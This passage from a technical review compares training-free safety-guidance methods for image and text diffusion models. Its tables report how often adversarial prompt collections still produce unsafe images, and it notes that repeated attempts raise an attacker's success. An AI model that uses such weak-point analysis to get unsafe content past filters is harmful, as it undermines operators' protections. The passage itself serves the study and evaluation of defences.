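| Unguided | 25.2% | 78.5% | – | 19.4 |
| SLD, weak | 19.5% | 74.7% | 0.17 | 20.7 |
| SLD, medium | 15.3% | 68.0% | 0.34 | 22.5 |
| SLD, strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 0.45 | 25.8 |
| SLD, maximum | 10.0% | 33.8% | 0.56 | 33.9 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 0.39 | 20.8 |

Stronger SLD settings make images safer but reduce their quality, even for harmless prompts, as one would expect when the weight follows the odds so loosely. SP-Guard avoids most of this loss in quality, but it isn't always safer. On MMA-Diffusion, another adversarial collection, 48.6% of SP-Guard's images were unsafe, compared with 41.9% for SLD at its strongest setting.

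### The Safe Denoiser

A written list cannot describe everything that an operator wants to exclude. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use example images instead. Their method rests on an identity for the posterior mean m. Some of the clean images that could have produced x are unsafe, with average u, and the others are safe, with average s. Since m = p · u + (1 − p) · s,

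s = m + p/(1 − p) · (m − u)

Replacing m with s in every denoising step is the same as exact negative guidance. In a two-dimensional test with the correct guidance weight, samples covered the whole safe area and stayed out of the unsafe one. Some samples landed in the unsafe area when the weight was halved, and when it was doubled, samples stayed out of both the unsafe area and a margin around it.

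For real images, the method approximates u by a weighted average of N unsafe reference images, in which each counts according to how likely it is to become x when noised. The odds are harder to obtain. Their denominator would require a comparison of x with all the safe training images, of which there can be billions. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the numerator and replace the rest with a constant η that the user tunes:

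weight = η · (average density of x under the noised reference images)

They justify this by arguing that both the true odds and the numerator rise as x becomes more likely to be unsafe, but that is not always true. The table shows the two-value example at ᾱ = 0.5, with −1 as the only reference and η chosen to give the correct weight at x = −0.71.

| Noisy sample x | p | Correct weight | Approximate weight |
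|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.997 | 286 | 1.4 |
| −0.71 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| +0.71 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.0 |

The sample at −2 is the most certain to end at −1, yet its approximate weight is lower than the weight at −0.71, because few noised versions of −1 lie as far out as −2. The correct weight would move the predicted clean value from about −1 to +1, but the approximate weight moves it by only 0.01.

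Kim and colleagues apply the correction only at critical timesteps near the start of the run. Applying it late in the run damaged the images because an average of reference images acts as structured noise when the model is refining detail. When they combine the method with text-based guidance, they also skip the correction for any sample whose weight falls below a threshold. A moderate threshold worked better than correcting every sample.

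The main nudity test of the Safe Denoiser used 515 nude images as references, and the correction added 0.02 seconds to a generation time of about 3 to 4 seconds. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the Safe Denoiser alone reduced the share of images that a nudity detector flagged from 96.2% to 63.3%. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 started from a lower rate on Ring-A-Bell, which the method reduced from 30.4% to 20.3%.

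Results across several kinds of harm were more modest. With 3,000 references covering seven categories, the average probability of inappropriate content fell from 0.223 to 0.187. Adding the method to SAFREE, which removes unsafe meaning from the prompt's numerical representation, lowered the average from 0.153 to 0.144 but raised the probability for two categories, illegal activity and shocking content.

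Two further tests show how much the results depend on the tuned weight. When an ImageNet model was given the class "Chihuahua" and Chihuahua photographs as examples of what to avoid, a classifier recognised none of its images as Chihuahuas, down from 68%. When a model that generates human faces was given women as the unwanted group, the share of women fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%, although the exact weight would have reduced it to zero.

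### Steering the prompt instead of the image

If a safety classifier for clean images is available, a sampler can apply it to the posterior mean and follow the gradient, exactly as in DPS. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the classifier's score must be proportional to the true probability of safety, or guidance will distort the distribution of images. A classifier can rank images correctly without meeting this condition.

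Their method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), uses the same gradient to change the text embedding e, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. During sampling, the current posterior mean receives a safety score g, and the embedding moves to

e + ρ · ∇_e g

before the network makes the prediction that the sampler will use. For small ρ, they prove that the effect on the image is the same as adding ordinary guidance, with the probability of safety replaced by

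exp(ρ · ∇_e g · ∇_e log p_t(x | e))

This quantity is high for noisy images that become more likely when the prompt changes in the safer direction.

With STG, the sampler always follows the network's own prediction for some embedding, and Na and colleagues found that this made errors in the classifier's scale less damaging. But early in sampling the safety score comes from a blurred average, so the embedding can move in an unhelpful direction. The method also cannot completely exclude unsafe images if the model sometimes produces them even for the adjusted embedding.

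Na and colleagues report that STG removed nudity, violence and artists' styles more reliably than earlier methods, including those that retrain the model and those that don't, while keeping the main content of the prompt. Their safety score for nudity can come from NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, in which case the finished images need to be tested with a different detector.

### Concept Removal Guidance

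Choi and colleagues avoid both the odds and the extra classifier. Their method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), measures the presence of the unwanted concept from the model's own noise predictions:

presence = ‖ε_prompt − ε_no text‖² − ‖ε_prompt − ε_concept‖²

The value is high when the prompt changes the prediction a lot and brings it close to the prediction for the concept. Choi and colleagues derive it from the average log-likelihood of the concept in the images the prompt produces. At every step, they add the value for the current predicted image to a running average over the earlier steps.

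If the total is below a threshold τ, the sampler proceeds as usual. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings the total back to τ. With Δ = ε_concept − ε_no text, the change is to subtract ω · Δ, where

ω = (presence − τ) / (k · ‖Δ‖²)

and k controls how much the current step counts. Choi and colleagues found that multiplying ω by a further factor above 1 made removal more reliable.

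A 10% error in the excess over the threshold now changes the push by 10%, whereas a similar error in p when p is near 1 could change the odds tenfold. The formula's own weakness is that the push becomes large if earlier steps have built up an excess and the current predictions for the concept and for no text nearly coincide, because ‖Δ‖ is then small.

Early steps remain difficult because their predictions all resemble each other. In the two-value example with no prompt, the presence of −1 at ᾱ = 0.01 is −0.0099 for a typical noisy version of −1 and −0.0103 for one of +1. A threshold can hardly separate these values, but it can easily separate the corresponding values at ᾱ = 0.5, which are −0.06 and −3.1. With a real prompt, the predictions contain information about the request from the start, as in SP-Guard, but this information again describes the prompt more than the individual image.

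Choi and colleagues report that the method reduced successful attacks across several collections of adversarial prompts while preserving output quality for harmless prompts. They also used it to remove violence and to suppress Van Gogh's style without affecting other artists' styles.

### The dispute over timing

Kim and colleagues correct the image only at the start of the run. Yu and Moon also favour strong early guidance, because the text prompt shapes the image mainly in the early steps. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* that negative prompts applied early can produce the thing they are meant to remove.

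Ban and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps. For the prompt "professional office woman", one starting noise produced a woman without glasses. When they added the negative prompt "glasses" for only the first few steps, the woman in the finished image wore glasses. The glasses disappeared again when they applied the negative prompt for more steps. They call the appearance of the negated object "reverse activation" and show a similar case in which the Eiffel Tower appears in a view of Paris.

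They explain this using attention maps, which record the parts of the image that the network connects with each word. The word "glasses" matched the woman's face within the first four steps when it was in an ordinary prompt, but only from about the eighth step, once a face had formed, when it was in a negative prompt. Until then, the network places the unwanted object somewhere in the image without regard to the rest of the scene. Subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from an empty sky still leaves a tower-shaped mark, and the model may later turn it into a tower.

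To test this, Ban and colleagues measured how far a negative prompt shifts the prediction for the ordinary prompt toward the unwanted object. They found a shift in that direction over five pairs of prompts with ten random seeds each. They also argue that predictions have momentum, since those at neighbouring steps are up to 99.5% similar. This evidence is weaker because, at high noise, the predicted noise is almost the same as the noisy image, which changes little in one step, so the similarity would be high even without momentum.

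They then varied the starting step. Removing an object took about ten steps of negative prompting starting from the first step, but about four starting from the sixth. After step 11, removal no longer worked. They recommend steps 5 to 15, which agrees with Moreira and colleagues' sliding-window experiment.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "early". SP-Guard starts guiding only after a fifth of the run, and the window Ban and colleagues recommend opens after about a sixth. Both sides agree that late intervention works badly, so they disagree only about the first few steps.

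Differences between the signals explain much of what remains:

- **Strength.** In the office example, the woman would have had no glasses anyway. If such a prompt produces glasses 10% of the time, the correct weight at the first step is 0.11, but a negative prompt applies its full fixed weight. Kim and colleagues' threshold switches off the correction for samples that seem safe.
- **Direction.** Exact guidance compares "office woman with glasses" with "office woman", so the network could place the glasses on her face. A negative prompt gives it only the word "glasses". The Safe Denoiser compares the predicted image with an average of whole reference images, which early on affects the broad composition.
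- **Prompts.** Kim and colleagues mostly tested prompts that nearly always led to nudity, for which a strong push is correct from the first step. Ban and colleagues removed ordinary objects from harmless scenes.
- **Aims.** Ban and colleagues wanted to keep the rest of the picture unchanged. A safety system can accept a different picture if it is harmless.

The last difference affects how to read their main results. They generated images from 1,000 captions from each of six data sets, with five seeds per caption, and tried to remove one object from each image. According to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, the two schedules removed the object 54% and 63% of the time. Human judges put the figures at 65% and 80%. The results table's caption assigns the higher figures to the recommended window, but the table's ratios and the paper's text are consistent only if the negative prompt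 removed more objects when it ran through all 30 steps. The shorter window had the advantage of leaving the image closer to the original.

Skipping the first steps therefore seems to make removal somewhat less effective, at least with negative prompts. Reverse activation is mainly a reason not to apply a correction early and then stop. The Safe Denoiser does this, yet its results show a large net reduction in nudity. The correction may still have introduced nudity in a few images, since the average rate can fall while some images get worse. A direct test would give both signals the correct weight and apply them over the same windows of steps on the same prompts.

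Some recent models produce an image in only one to eight steps, which leaves little choice about when to apply guidance. Guo and Du report that ordinary negative prompts fail in these models, giving oversaturated images or a mixture of the wanted and the unwanted. Their method, VSF, reverses the negative prompt's contribution inside the network's attention layers, so parts of the image that respond more to the unwanted concept receive a stronger correction. On 200 difficult pairs of prompts, VSF scored 0.42 to 0.55 for leaving out the unwanted element. Earlier methods scored 0.32 to 0.38 in such models, and ordinary negative prompts scored 0.30 in a slower model.

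### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models begin with a row of masks and reveal words in steps, many at a time. In the standard masked version, a word stays fixed once revealed, so an early mistake is more strictly permanent than it is in image generation.

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, May 2026) adapts the Safe Denoiser to text. It replaces the posterior mean with the model's table of probabilities for each word at each position, and it uses unsafe texts as the references. Like the Safe Denoiser, it shifts the prediction away from a weighted average of the references, with each weighted by how likely it is to have become the current partly masked text.

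If noising keeps each word with probability α and masks it otherwise, a reference text produces the current one with probability

α^(revealed words) · (1 − α)^(masked words)

provided that every revealed word agrees with the reference. With α = 0.25, one matching word and three masks, this is 0.25 · 0.75³ ≈ 0.11. If the revealed word differs from the reference, the probability is zero. With exact probabilities and a limited set of references, the method would soon ignore every text that was not a word-for-word copy of one of them. This would suit the protection of memorised documents but not the avoidance of a harmful subject. Yusuf and colleagues use a relaxed formula that tolerates mismatches and adjusts for length, and they acknowledge that their estimate is then no longer unbiased.

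Yusuf and colleagues apply the correction at constant strength from the start of the run, and stopping after about the first quarter of the steps worked best. At the start, all positions are masked and every reference fits equally well, so the correction depends only on how often each word occurs at each position in the unsafe texts, without any context. They report large reductions in hazardous output, reproduction of memorised text and successful attacks, while the text remained fluent. The method needed only 500 to 1,000 references.

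They describe the method as steering text toward provably safe regions. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up with two of the same authors, withdraws that claim and states that the implementation has no theoretical safety guarantee, because it replaces the odds with a tuned constant times the numerator. The Safe Denoiser for images makes the same replacement, so the same objection applies.

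The follow-up's method, SADDER, compares the network's internal state at each position with the average states for harmful and for safe answers. It applies the earlier correction only where the state is closer to the harmful average. On masked models and on models that can revise any word later, this gave a better balance of safety, text quality and computing time than earlier methods.

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues also prove when the new correction is exact. Its strength at each position must equal the odds that the text is unsafe under that position's target distribution, which is again the factor p/(1 − p). Because all selected positions share one strength and the others receive none, the odds must be equal at every selected position and zero elsewhere. Real text will rarely meet this condition, so SADDER makes the correction more precise but does not restore the guarantee.

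### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), also from October, proposes a remedy for image generators that does not use the odds. It argues that existing methods rely too heavily on a single description of unsafe content, using it to define what to avoid, detect it, choose the direction of guidance and decide when to stop. This works poorly when harmful and harmless features overlap, as in an underwear advertisement.

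The method, DSC, adds a controller to SLD or SAFREE. At each step, the controller measures how well a candidate correction matches the evidence of unsafe content, how compatible the correction is with the prompt's harmless content, and how much the two directions overlap. It then applies a full correction, a milder one that protects the harmless content, or none beyond the underlying method's own. A further factor reduces the correction when the controller determines that it should return control to the underlying method.

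The table combines results from *Decoupled Safety Control* and from Kim and colleagues. Their figures are identical for the methods that both tested. The three middle columns give the share of adversarial prompts whose images a nudity detector flagged. Safety-Guided Flow is another method that changes the sampling path.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless prompts |
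|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 |
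| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 |

DSC has the lowest attack rate in every column. Its margin over Safety-Guided Flow is less certain on Ring-A-Bell, which had only 79 prompts in Kim and colleagues' test. With one image per prompt, DSC's 2.5% is two images and Safety-Guided Flow's 5.1% is four. MMA-Diffusion had 1,000 prompts, and the difference there is far too large to be chance. Kim and colleagues caution that their own better FIDs need not mean visibly better pictures, and the same applies to the better FIDs here. Images also matched harmless prompts slightly less well with DSC than with SLD or SAFREE alone.

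The controller measures similarities between directions and compares them with thresholds its designers chose. None of these measurements estimates the probability of unsafe content, so DSC lowers the measured rates of unsafe content without bounding them. The rates also remain high for a system under attack. If each image from a prompt had an independent 16.7% chance of being unsafe, five attempts would produce at least one unsafe image about 60% of the time.

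### Formal sets and fuzzy concepts

The red-pixel constraint and the molecular filter define formal sets whose membership a program can check, so p is exactly 0 or 1 for a finished sample. No such program exists for nudity, violence or artistic style, and Takagi and Sugiyama note that the probability for these concepts varies smoothly even between finished images. Under PU Steering's target with λ = 4, an image with a 0.5 probability of counting as Van Gogh keeps (1 − 0.5)⁴, or a sixteenth, of its original density, so even an exact sampler for this target would sometimes produce such an image.

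The measured rates also depend on how images are classified as unsafe. Kim and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet gave it a nudity probability above 0.6, the same rule they had used to choose their reference images. Yu and Moon averaged four classifiers. For the same unguided model, Kim and colleagues reported a rate of 96.2% on MMA-Diffusion and 80.9% on UnlearnDiff, while Yu and Moon reported 67.3% and 27.2%. Kim and colleagues used only the sexual prompts from UnlearnDiff, which may explain much of the gap on that benchmark.

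A classifier threshold defines a formal set. An operator can discard every image with a NudeNet probability above 0.6, which guarantees that no released image exceeds that threshold, but some may still show nudity that NudeNet missed. Copying is easier to define than nudity. Sparse Repellency, an earlier method that Kim and colleagues compare with theirs, pushes a sample away whenever its predicted clean image comes within a fixed distance of a listed image. This doesn't guarantee that the finished image stays outside that distance, but a program can measure the distance exactly and reject any image that is too close.
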